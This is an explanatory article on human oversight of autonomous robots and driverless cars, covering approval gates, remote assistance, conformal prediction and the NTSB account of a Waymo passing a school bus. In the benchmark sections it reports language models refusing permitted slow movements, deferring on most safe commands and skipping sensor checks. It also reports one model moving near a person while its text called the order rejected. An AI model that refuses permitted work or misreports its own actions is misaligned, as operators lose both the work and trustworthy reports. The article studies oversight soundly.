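# Human oversight and auditing of AI reasoning in safety-critical robots

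## Three points at which a person can check a robot

Human oversight of robots means that people approve, monitor and later review what a robot does autonomously. It matters most where a mistake can injure someone, as with driverless cars, surgical robots, drones and humanoids that work beside people. Engineers used to build driverless cars from separate modules for recognising objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. Many newer systems instead use a learned policy, a model that developers train on data to turn sensor input into a robot's actions. Developers don't write the rules that a learned policy applies, so the people responsible for the robot can't look them up afterwards and need another way to check its decisions.

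A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and words into robot actions. Some VLAs first write a reasoning trace, a short text about the scene and the intended action. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model for driving. It receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, writes a sentence or so linking a driving decision to its causes, and then outputs a path for roughly the next six seconds, as 64 points a tenth of a second apart. NVIDIA reports that the whole pass takes 99 milliseconds. The text comes first partly because the model is prompted to write it first. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reproduces an instruction to output the reasoning and "then output the future trajectory".

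A second component turns this into motion. It starts from random noise and refines it, step by step, into values for acceleration and curvature. While it does so it draws on the language model's stored internal state, which covers the camera images as well as the written text, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains. So the path can depend on the text, on the images directly, or on some mixture, and a sensible sentence beside a sensible path does not prove that the one produced the other. (Researchers call that property faithfulness, and testing for it takes experiments of its own.)

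Suppose such a model is driving an empty taxi on a city street with a 35 mph limit. A school bus has stopped on the other side of the road, and the taxi stops too. Its reasoning trace reads something like "school bus ahead, possibly loading children, remain stopped", and the system must decide whether to proceed. This example is a composite of a model like NVIDIA's and remote staff like those at today's robotaxi companies, but it closely resembles a real case in Austin in January 2026. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car passed a bus that was loading pupils after a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to a question about the bus's signals.

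### Before, during and after

A person can check the taxi's decision at three moments.

| | Approval before the action | Monitoring during it | Audit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds, or longer if the car can safely stand still | Whatever the hazard leaves, often a second or two | Days to months |
| What the person sees | Live camera views, the car's question, perhaps a proposed plan | The road itself, or a video feed | Logs, video, the question and its answer, any reasoning trace |
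| What the person can change | Whether the car goes, and by which path | Speed and steering, or a stop | Software, training, staffing, procedures |
| Which errors the person can still undo | All of them | Those the car has not yet carried out | None in this case, only their repetition |

Approval depends on the robot being able to wait. At 35 mph a car covers about a metre and a half in the tenth of a second that Alpamayo-R1 needs for one plan, and nearly 50 metres in the three seconds a person might take to look at a picture and answer. A person can't approve ten plans a second, but can approve an occasional decision if the car has already stopped or can carry on safely in the meantime. The designers must also provide for the case where no answer comes. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Edward Markey that if no answer came, one of the company's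 driverless trucks would make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter in the same series gives the average interval between request and advice as "a matter of seconds". Most of that is the time a person takes to read the scene, since Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad.

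Before the taxi moves, a wrong plan has not put a child in danger, and getting a second opinion only takes time. But a taxi that waits in a traffic lane holds up everyone behind it, and a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in flight to wait.

Once the taxi pulls away, if a child steps out from behind the bus, a person watching can brake or steer only within the distance that remains. In this example there may be no one watching, since Waymo states that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They answer requests and return to a common pool, with about 70 on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026. Software therefore has to monitor the manoeuvre.

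An auditor has far more time and usually far more information, because the outcome is known and the records can be compared. But the delay can be long. The NTSB published its first account of the Austin event seven weeks later and had not yet determined a probable cause. By then Waymo had recalled more than 3,000 cars, in December 2025, to correct how they behaved around school buses. In November 2026, more than a year after its first inquiry, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a new one into whether that correction had worked, because most of the violations had come after the company declared it complete, as Reuters reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

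### Who has to watch

A car's type of automation determines whether anybody must monitor it while it is moving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard most of the industry uses, distinguishes six levels of automation, of which Levels 2 to 4 are the most relevant here.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch for hazards and be ready to correct the system at any moment. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within set conditions. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must respond when the system requests a takeover or when something on the car obviously breaks. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over. If it fails or reaches the edge of its permitted conditions, it brings the car to a stable stop, which the standard calls a minimal risk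 condition.

At Level 2, a person must monitor the driving, but at Level 3 they only need to be receptive to an alarm. SAE International illustrates the difference with a ringing telephone, which someone can hear without having monitored the telephone. If the car does not brake for the school bus, a Level 2 driver must see the bus and brake. A Level 3 user only has to notice the alarm, which helps only if the system detects the problem and raises one.

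The taxi in the example is a Level 4 vehicle, so under the taxonomy no human has the job of watching it pass the bus. A level describes the role the designers assign, so a Level 2 driver who is reading messages still counts as the driver. The levels are technical categories, and legislators may assign legal duties differently.

### Advice, permission, remote driving and the emergency stop

When the taxi does contact a person, the effect of that person's answer varies greatly between companies. The useful test is whether the person or the taxi makes the final decision.

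In what the standard calls remote assistance, a distant person supplies information or a suggestion while the automated system keeps driving. Waymo and Aurora both describe their services this way. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help by themselves before an agent has answered.

Permission is a stronger check, because the robot proposes an action and waits until a person agrees. Engineers call the point where it waits an approval gate. May Mobility's letter describes agents who can approve choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Motional's cars come to a safe stop and send the agent a description of the situation with a proposed plan, which the agent may accept or replace. If nobody can resolve the matter remotely, the car stays where it is and Motional may send staff to it. Both companies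 say the driving system checks the road again when it is about to act, and can refuse to move even if the agent has approved.

Requests for information and requests for permission are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" is formally a request for information, but if the car will proceed on a "no" and stay put on a "yes", the answer works as permission, whatever the company calls it.

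In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and can overrule the automated system. Tesla's letter says that the company reserves this for rare cases in which everything else has failed, and that an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at no more than 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, though it has built a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with its wheels at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

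An emergency stop requires the least judgement, because the person only has to recognise that the robot should stop moving, not decide what it should do instead. Stopping is usually enough for a robot arm, but it may not be for a car, since a car stopped in a fast lane is also a hazard. Under the SAE taxonomy, a Level 4 system therefore responds to a passenger's request by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, and it may delay handing over control until it has done so.

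### The two errors of a checker

A remote agent, a passenger or another piece of software that checks the taxi's decisions can make two kinds of error. The checker can miss a wrong decision and let the taxi pass a bus whose lights are flashing, or reject a right decision and keep the taxi waiting behind an empty bus that has parked for the day. It is easy to reduce one kind of error if the other is ignored, since a checker who rejects every decision will never miss a wrong one.

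*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) measured both errors, refusing safe actions and allowing unsafe ones, with a language model as the checker. At Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, the researchers gave several models control of a humanoid robot, mostly through scripted text with simulated sensor readings, and a short list of safety rules. One rule capped movement at 30% of full speed when a person stood within a metre. With someone 0.85 metres away and an order to advance at 60% speed, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to move at all, although the rules allowed a slow advance. With someone 0.6 metres away, GPT-4o-mini carried out an order to move at 50% speed, although its text output described the order as rejected. In a simulation, a larger open model, qwen3:30b, avoided all violations by refusing 62% of its commands. These are small models,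 well behind the best of late 2026, so the rates should not carry over, but the reason for counting both errors still applies.

Measuring them is hard when failures are rare. In one arm of the Fraunhofer experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash committed no violations in 500 commands. If each command independently has the same chance *p* of a violation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^500, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.6%. A perfect score over 500 commands is therefore compatible with a violation rate of about one in 170. The second arm, which used a shortened conversation history, produced one violation. Assuming independence is also generous. GPT-4o-mini's five runs of the same script produced 0, 6, 0, 13 and 0 violations, so a tester who stopped after the first run would have reported none. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that violation-free operation can be "bounded but not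 certified".

Error rates are harder to measure with a human checker, because only the robot's wrong decisions can reveal a miss. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the taxi fleet's proposals is wrong, and that agents miss a tenth of the wrong ones and reject 1% of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, ten are wrong and the agents miss one. One miss in ten is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. The agents also reject about 1,000 sound proposals along with nine wrong ones. To measure the rate of needless refusals, someone has to tell these apart without seeing an outcome, because the taxi never made the manoeuvre. Misses can be just as hard to detect. Most cars that wrongly pass a school bus hit nobody, and the trip looks normal unless a camera on the bus records the violation.

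All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned declined to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate an error rate from a count of known mistakes.

### Limits that wait for nobody

For some dangers, designers leave both the model and the human out of the decision. The Fraunhofer humanoid must stop if a person comes within half a metre of it. A sensor measures the distance, and a few lines of code compare it with the threshold.

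The most obvious reason is time. In the full-history runs, the three commercial language models took a median of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds per command, and a small model on a local machine took 1.26 seconds. A certified protective stop reacts within milliseconds. A robot approaching at one metre per second would cover the half metre in half a second, long before any of the commercial models replied, and a remote operator who needs "a matter of seconds" would do no better. Bajrami and colleagues therefore assign time-critical limits to deterministic monitors on board the robot and leave the language model only decisions that can be made at conversational speed.

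A threshold rule is useful even when the model is fast, as Alpamayo-R1 is at a tenth of a second per pass. Engineers can test the rule exhaustively, which they cannot do with a learned policy, and the rule keeps working when the model does not. During one early run with the camera off and a person nearby, Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times in a loop without finishing its reply, and the robot became unresponsive, but a limit outside the model would still have worked.

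Cars have comparable devices. SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking out of its levels of driving automation because the system intervenes only for a moment and does not relieve the driver of any lasting part of the driving.

A fixed limit depends on accurate measurement. In 3 of the 61 violations by the commercial models, the sensor reported a permissible distance when the true distance was too short, and a simple rule with the same cut-off would have failed too. Designers can add a margin to allow for sensor error, but they can't do this for an instruction like "do not hand the tool blade-first", because no sensor reading corresponds to it.

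Like the blade example, the rule about school buses depends on interpreting a picture, although it looks as precise as the half-metre limit. Stopping for flashing red lights takes one line of code, but the learned model must first decide whether the yellow shape across the road is a school bus and whether the red points on it are its signals or a reflection. When the model is unsure, a person decides.

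## How a robot decides when to ask a person

A robot can use a fixed rule, an uncertainty threshold or a failure predictor to decide when to ask a person. Under a fixed rule, it asks in every case of a certain kind. A driverless taxi might ask at every stopped school bus, regardless of its model's confidence. With an uncertainty threshold, the robot asks when the model's scores are too evenly spread, such as 55% for "school bus" and 40% for "parked coach". With a failure predictor, it asks when a separate estimate gives the planned action a poor chance of working, even if the scene is familiar and the model scores one interpretation far above the rest.

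The triggers that make a robot ask a person miss different problems. Rules miss hazards that nobody listed, and an uncertainty threshold misses mistakes the model makes confidently. A failure predictor learns from earlier attempts, so it is least reliable in situations the robot has never encountered.

### A gate built on hazard rules

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, an approval gate that a user's command must pass before a language model turns it into robot code. The gate authorises the command, defers it to a person or rejects it.

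In one of the researchers' examples, a robot is told to "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". A language model (GPT-4o in the tests) first fills in a grid of 12 cells. It checks the task itself, the surroundings and what is known about the person served for four kinds of hazard: physical harm, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangers that the finished task would leave behind. It rates each hazard's severity, judges whether anything can prevent it, and lists missing facts that matter. The next step matches each hazard to a template in a library that the researchers wrote, and the template gives the conditions that would prevent the harm. Ordinary code then goes through a list of rules in order and stops at the first that applies.

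| Order | What the code finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone | Reject |
| 2 | A severe hazard that may or may not be preventable | Defer and ask the user |
| 3 | A hazard with no template in the library | Defer until someone writes a template |
| 4 | A missing fact that the language model marked as critical | Defer and ask the user |
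| 5 | A hazard of critical severity that the language model was unsure it had identified correctly | Defer and ask the user |
| 6 | None of these | Authorise |

If the daughter's age is missing and the language model has marked it as critical, the robot asks the user for it under rule 4. The analysis can run again once the user answers. An authorised command includes its prevention conditions. Software checks the plan against these conditions in advance and again before and after each action, and halts the robot if any condition fails.

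In a benchmark of 230 written commands, SafeGate authorised 77 of 83 safe commands and none of 100 unsafe ones. SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that test commands against constraints, authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o, given only a single prompt offering the same three answers, also authorised no unsafe commands, but it deferred on 48% of the safe ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash deferred on almost 80% of the safe commands.

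SafeGate did much worse on the ambiguous commands, deferring on 28.3% of them, against 91.3% for GPT-4o on its own. This looks more like a high miss rate than selectivity, because the benchmark treats a question as the correct response to these commands. Obi and colleagues read it as selectivity, since the gate can settle some ambiguous commands by analysis. The misses probably come from GPT-4o rather than the rules, because the code can defer over a missing fact only if the model has identified the gap and marked it as critical. The rules always produce the same decision from the same hazard report, but they rely on GPT-4o to generate that report.

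The perfect score on unsafe commands also calls for caution, because no misses in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%, and the same researchers supplied both the benchmark and the first version of the template library. They also ran 30 simulated household scenarios, all of them hazardous. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28, but a gate that refused everything would have scored as well as SafeGate.

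### Leaving the decision to the language model

A simpler design would give the language model a list of limits and rely on it to stop and ask when one applied. The Fraunhofer humanoid benchmark used sessions long enough to show whether models keep checking. Bajrami and colleagues ran 40 sessions of 100 commands each, testing each of four models five times with the full conversation history and five times with a shortened one. They instructed every model to check the relevant sensors before each movement.

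Once the battery had dropped below 15%, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped checking the camera and distance for up to 15 commands in a row, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for up to 12. The skipped checks did no harm because the low battery was reason enough to refuse. In four of its five full-history sessions, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing commands because of an earlier camera disconnection, for up to eight commands in a row after the camera had come back on.

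Runs with the same setup could also produce very different results. Each session had 17 moments when the rules called for slowing down rather than refusing. With the full history, Claude Haiku 4.5 slowed down at none of these moments in three sessions and at 13 to 15 of them in the other two.

When the history was shortened to the last 20 messages and a summary, procedural lapses such as skipped sensor checks and needless refusals fell by 42% to 57% in the three commercial models. But GPT-4o-mini's violations nearly doubled, from 3.8 to 7.2 per session, and most were breaches of the speed limit near a person. Although its lapses fell overall, it also skipped sensor checks on more commands, 28.8 per session instead of 18.4. Bajrami and colleagues attribute the extra skipped checks to the loss of the early exchanges that had established the pattern of checking every sensor.

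The benchmark scored refusals and violations, not questions to the operator, so applying its results to questions is an inference. It seems fairly safe, because a model that has stopped reading the distance sensor can't detect that someone has come close, so nothing prompts it to ask. Newer models may keep checking for longer, but a developer would have to measure that over a full working shift. Until then, it makes more sense for ordinary code to trigger these questions, just as it enforces the half-metre limit. The language model would still ask about ambiguous wording, such as which of two bowls the user meant.

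### Conformal prediction

The obvious time to ask about that kind of ambiguity is when the model is uncertain, but a language model's scores are not dependable probabilities. A model may be right only 70% of the time when it gives an option 90%, so a cut-off chosen by feel offers no guarantee. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the cut-off from past cases with known answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for robots that plan in language, with a system called KnowNo.

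Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and its probabilities for the letters A to E become the scores. (Scoring whole sentences would work badly, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.)

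Before deployment, the developers collect *N* calibration tasks and label the right option in each. For every task they calculate a nonconformity score:

*s* = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the right option)

A high score means the model did badly on that task. The developers sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉

where *ε* is the error rate they will permit and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q̂*. On a new task, every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q̂* stays in the set. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks.

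With 99 calibration tasks and 10% permitted error, the developers take the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.80, options with a probability of at least 0.20 are kept. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and the other three options 0.05 each, two options remain and the robot asks which bowl the user meant. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given that option 0.90, only one would remain and the robot would go ahead.

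The new task also has a nonconformity score, although nobody can calculate it without knowing the right answer. If the new task comes from the same source as the calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among their scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, 0.80. When it is, the right option has a probability of at least 0.20, so it is in the set. If the person then always picks the right option, the robot fails on at most 10% of tasks.

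That argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A worse model produces a higher *q̂*, which makes the sets larger, so the robot asks more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5 in their kitchen tasks, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, against a target of 85%, but the share of tasks in which the robot asked a question rose from 67% to 86%.

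Tasks with several steps need an adjustment, because each action changes the situation the robot faces next. KnowNo treats the whole sequence as one calibration example and scores it by its worst step, so the permitted error covers the whole task instead of each step.

In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a user's partly unstated preferences. The target was to choose the right plan in 75% of trials. The robot did so in 76%, compared with 41% when it could not ask, but it asked at least one question in 92% of trials. In the kitchen, the robot planned correctly in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, because the guarantee for choosing a plan does not cover failures in carrying it out. The robots asked so often partly because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. A simpler way of building the set, which adds options until their probabilities reach a fixed total,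 produced correct plans in the kitchen at the same rate but needed help in even more tasks (81%).

### What the guarantee assumes

The counting argument fails if the new task comes from different conditions than the calibration tasks. A taxi company that calibrates in dry weather has no guarantee in snow, and the method does not detect the change.

Even under the right conditions, the 10% failure limit is an average over tasks. A robot that fails every task of one type still meets it if that type makes up no more than a tenth of the total and the robot gets the rest right. The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration tasks, about one calibration set in a hundred would leave the right option among the robot's candidates less than roughly 82% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration tasks and a stricter threshold, so that the target held with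 99% confidence for the calibration set they actually had.

The guarantee also assumes the person answers correctly. Suppose the robot asks for help on 30% of tasks and 5% of the answers are wrong. Wrong answers then add at most 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5 percentage points of failures, which raises the bound from 10% to 11.5%. People do give wrong answers in real use, as the remote agent in Austin did about the school bus.

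Human errors that add 1.5 percentage points matter little when the target failure rate is 10%, but safety-critical work needs far stricter targets. With a target of one failure in 10,000, the same errors would raise the bound from 0.01% to 1.51%. Nearly all of that would come from the people answering the robot's questions, so calibrating the robot better would barely change it.

A strict target also needs a lot of data. The position in the sorted list can't be greater than *N*, so *N* must be at least 1/*ε* − 1. A 1-in-10,000 target needs at least 9,999 calibration tasks. With fewer, no score is high enough to rule out an option, so the robot always asks. To have 99% confidence in one particular calibration set, as KnowNo does, the developers would need about 46,000 tasks.

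The labelling is feasible. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 multi-step examples, so 9,999 would take around 100 hours. The threshold is a bigger problem because, with exactly 9,999 tasks, the formula sets it to the largest score. If the model gave the right option a probability of only 0.001 on a single odd task, every option above 0.001 would stay in the set from then on, and the robot would ask almost every time. A very strict target is therefore only practical with a model that almost never gives the right answer a tiny probability.

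### Fewer questions, and questions about ability

*CoFineLLM* (2025) aims to reduce the number of questions by accounting for conformal prediction when training the planner, so that fewer options pass the threshold. It reports smaller prediction sets and fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with. *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that navigate by following verbal directions. *INSIGHT* (2025) develops triggers for help requests in VLAs.

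KnowNo also assumes that the robot can do whatever the person chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop that assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their robot arm samples ten possible motions from its learned policy, and a second model predicts what the cameras would show after each. A language model describes the predicted outcomes in words and scores them against the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction then trims the list. If one outcome is left, the robot acts. If several are left, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" is left, the learned policy has no suitable motion, and the robot asks a person to demonstrate the task by steering the arm.

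The researchers gave the arm 20 ambiguous instructions, such as "move the cup to a bin" when there were two bins. Without calibration, it carried out a wrong action in eight trials. With calibrated questions, it carried out a wrong action in two, succeeded in 13 and correctly asked for help in five. Twenty trials is a small sample, and the guarantee now depends on Yuan and colleagues' assumption that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are right. Still, their method distinguishes a request to clarify which bin was meant, which anyone who knows what they want can answer, from a request to demonstrate a new motion, which requires someone who can operate the arm.

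### Predicted failure, and who starts the intervention

A robot can understand an instruction perfectly and still fail to carry it out, for example by dropping a cup. Most of the evidence on predicting such failures comes from imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying people. A person corrects the robot while it works, and developers retrain it on the corrections. Either the person or the robot can start a correction.

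In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the person decides when to take over. A learned policy drove a car between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road (the stationary vehicles were simulated in the tests with a real car), and a human expert took over by turning the wheel whenever the situation looked unsafe. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed at each takeover. They averaged the values from the last quarter of the takeovers to get a threshold, which tied the expert's judgement of danger to a level of disagreement the car could measure. They also warned that the method doesn't suit tasks where people cannot recognise a danger and react quickly.

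*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets a robot ask a person to intervene when its situation is novel or when it predicts a high risk of failure. It measures novelty by how much the outputs of several networks differ, and it predicts failure with another network that estimates the robot's chance of reaching its goal from where it is. Predicting failure catches familiar but difficult moments, such as lowering a ring over a peg, where the networks may give similar outputs and the robot may still fail. The supervisor chooses how often the robot may interrupt. At a setting of 1%, the robot asks when either novelty or the predicted risk of failure is higher than 99% of the values it has recorded so far.

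The researchers compared it with HG-DAgger and with two older robot-initiated methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when it predicts that its action would differ greatly from a person's. The task was to put a ring over a peg in simulation. The counts are averages per successful training episode.

| Method | Who starts | Interventions | Human actions | Success alone | Success with help |
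|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person least often, but each interruption lasted much longer, and in total the person did about twice as much steering as with HG-DAgger. This is worthwhile only if being interrupted burdens the person more than steering does. Removing either trigger reduced the robot's unaided successes to 49 of 100. On a real surgical robot threading a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to mean much.

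ThriftyDAgger's advantage was clearer when ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they intervened 7.9 times on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks, even though the participants also played a memory game between requests. With HG-DAgger, they only had to watch the robots, but they intervened 10.6 times and the robots completed 5.1 tasks. SafeDAgger did worst, with 22.1 interventions and 3.0 completed tasks, so a robot that asks for help at the wrong times can be worse than one that never asks and leaves the person to watch.

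The results from Yuan and colleagues agree. They measured the share of each attempt that a person had to control, and counted a spoken question as a single step. When their robot arm placed a cup, the share was 6% with their own method, 10% with the person deciding when to step in, and 16% with EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot asks whenever its networks disagree. The figures for inserting a block were 5%, 6% and 26%. Disagreement is a poor trigger here because there are several good ways to pick up a cup, so the networks can disagree even when none of them is wrong.

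A robot can also learn when to ask for help by observing when people correct it. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a network on people's decisions to intervene, and the robot then asks less often as it improves. This depends on people intervening at the right moments and choosing better actions than the robot would have, though the second condition is uncertain. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who already knew how to operate robots remotely supervised a simulated robot during training, over about 2,000 attempts. The researchers used a fully trained policy to compare each correction with the action the robot would have taken. The person's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

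## Remote assistance for driverless cars

Robotaxi companies already run a system of this kind on public roads, in which the car sends questions to a remote employee, who answers them. Waymo has described its procedure in more detail than most of its competitors have, and federal investigators have published an account of a case in which it failed.

### One request from start to finish

A Waymo car may come to a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern that could either close a lane or shift it. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the car can then send a remote agent a question about which lane the cones are meant to close.

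According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, its cars sometimes request remote assistance as an extra check, even when the driving system could confidently proceed. The company keeps the limits of its system confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a fixed rule, an uncertainty threshold or a failure predictor triggers a given request.

Software passes the request to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D drawing of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. If an object appears in the video but not in the drawing, the car has probably missed it.

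Some answers influence the car more than others. The mildest is a fact, such as "the left lane is closed", which the driving system takes into account in its own planning. The agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated scenes, propose a path for it. (Some requests have little to do with driving, such as a check on whether the cabin is clean.)

While the agent reads the scene, the car keeps planning from its own sensors, and it checks the agent's advice before acting on it. Waymo's letter cites a video in which an agent suggests a route and the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross that route. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, then rejoins the road at the agent's suggestion. The driving software determines the steering and speed throughout. If it finds no safe way to follow the advice, the car can stop, and roadside staff may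 have to drive it away.

In that video, the car's sensors could detect the cyclist, so the car had grounds to reject the route. A wrong answer about what the cones mean is much harder to reject, since the car may have asked for help because it couldn't interpret them.

### The people who answer

About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. The US agents include the whole Event Response Team, the senior staff who deal with collisions, police and towing. The NTSB reported, for example, that after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

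In February, Waymo had about 70 agents for 3,000 cars. That ratio may no longer hold, because the fleet had grown to 4,488 by late November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Whether 70 agents are enough also depends on how many cars need help at the same time.

Agents train on simulations built from recorded events, then work on the live tools under supervision, and must pass a test for each type of request. They requalify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain before returning to live work.

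Waymo measures its remote assistance agents by correctness and handling time, and the two can conflict. An agent who rewinds the video to check a bus's lights takes longer than one who answers at a glance. Handling time is also easier to measure because software can time every answer. Judging correctness requires reviewing the scene again, which Waymo says its team leads do for a sample of events.

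### Why delay matters less for advice

Someone driving a car remotely over Waymo's connection to its American centres would see the road about 150 milliseconds late, and each steering command would take another 150 milliseconds to reach the car. At 35 mph, the car would travel 4.7 metres during that 300-millisecond round trip. Over the connection to the centres abroad, which takes 250 milliseconds each way, it would travel 7.8 metres. The driver's reaction time would add to both distances. The driver also couldn't see the effect of a correction until the round trip was over, which would make it easy to correct too much. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

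A low speed limit reduces the distance a car travels during communication delays. At Tesla's maximum of 10 mph for remote driving, a car moves only 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond signal round trip.

When remote staff only advise the car, it is either stopped or driving itself, so advice such as "the left lane is closed" is usually just as useful half a second later. A signal's round trip to the Philippines adds about 200 milliseconds to a process that already takes seconds.

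Advice can still go out of date, mostly because people need time to look and answer. Suppose a school bus turns on its red lights two seconds after the agent has looked at it, just before the agent clicks "No". Even over a perfect connection, an answer that was right when the agent decided on it would be wrong by the time it reached the car. The car can guard against this by checking the bus again before moving. The most useful figure would be the full time from request to answer, including the slowest cases, but Waymo gives only a rough average.

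### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms (the folding stop signs on the driver's side) were extended. The street has two lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane, with no divider. The weather was clear and the road dry. An unoccupied Waymo car was approaching in the left eastbound through-lane.

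The NTSB gives this order of events:

1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another passenger vehicle passed the bus, this time in the right eastbound lane.
5. An agent in Novi answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the passenger vehicle behind it followed.

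No crash occurred, but the January event came a month after Waymo had recalled its software over school buses, and Texas officials had counted at least 19 earlier violations, according to Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. Waymo said in December that a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then proceeding. The car might therefore have set off again in January without the agent's answer, which makes it harder to blame the agent alone.

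The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. It opened its inquiry in January 2026, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it would likely take 12 to 14 months. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) therefore overstates the NTSB's findings. The NTSB reports that the agent gave a wrong answer and describes what the car did next, but it does not explain why the agent gave that answer or establish what the car would have done without it.

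Two possible explanations that Markey's office asked about already look weak. One is that the agent lacked a US driver's licence, but the senator's worry was about overseas staff, and this agent was in Michigan. The other is that a slow connection delivered outdated information, but the connection probably had the shorter of Waymo's two typical delays. The stop arms were also still out when the car drove off, so even a picture several seconds old would most likely have shown them.

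### What the question left out

"Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. A "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. An agent who couldn't see any lights might also answer "No", although the car should then keep waiting. There is no option such as "can't tell" in the NTSB's account.

Flashing lights are off part of the time, so an agent who glances at the video could see them unlit. Nobody has established that this happened in Austin, but School Bus Fleet reported that Waymo arranged tests with the school district to study the lighting patterns of stop arms.

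The question also didn't name the stop arms or mention children at the kerb. Nor did it make clear that the answer would serve as permission to pass. "May the car pass this bus now?" would have made that clear. Separate questions about the lights, the stop arms and the door, each with a "can't tell" button, would take a few seconds longer to answer but would be harder to misunderstand.

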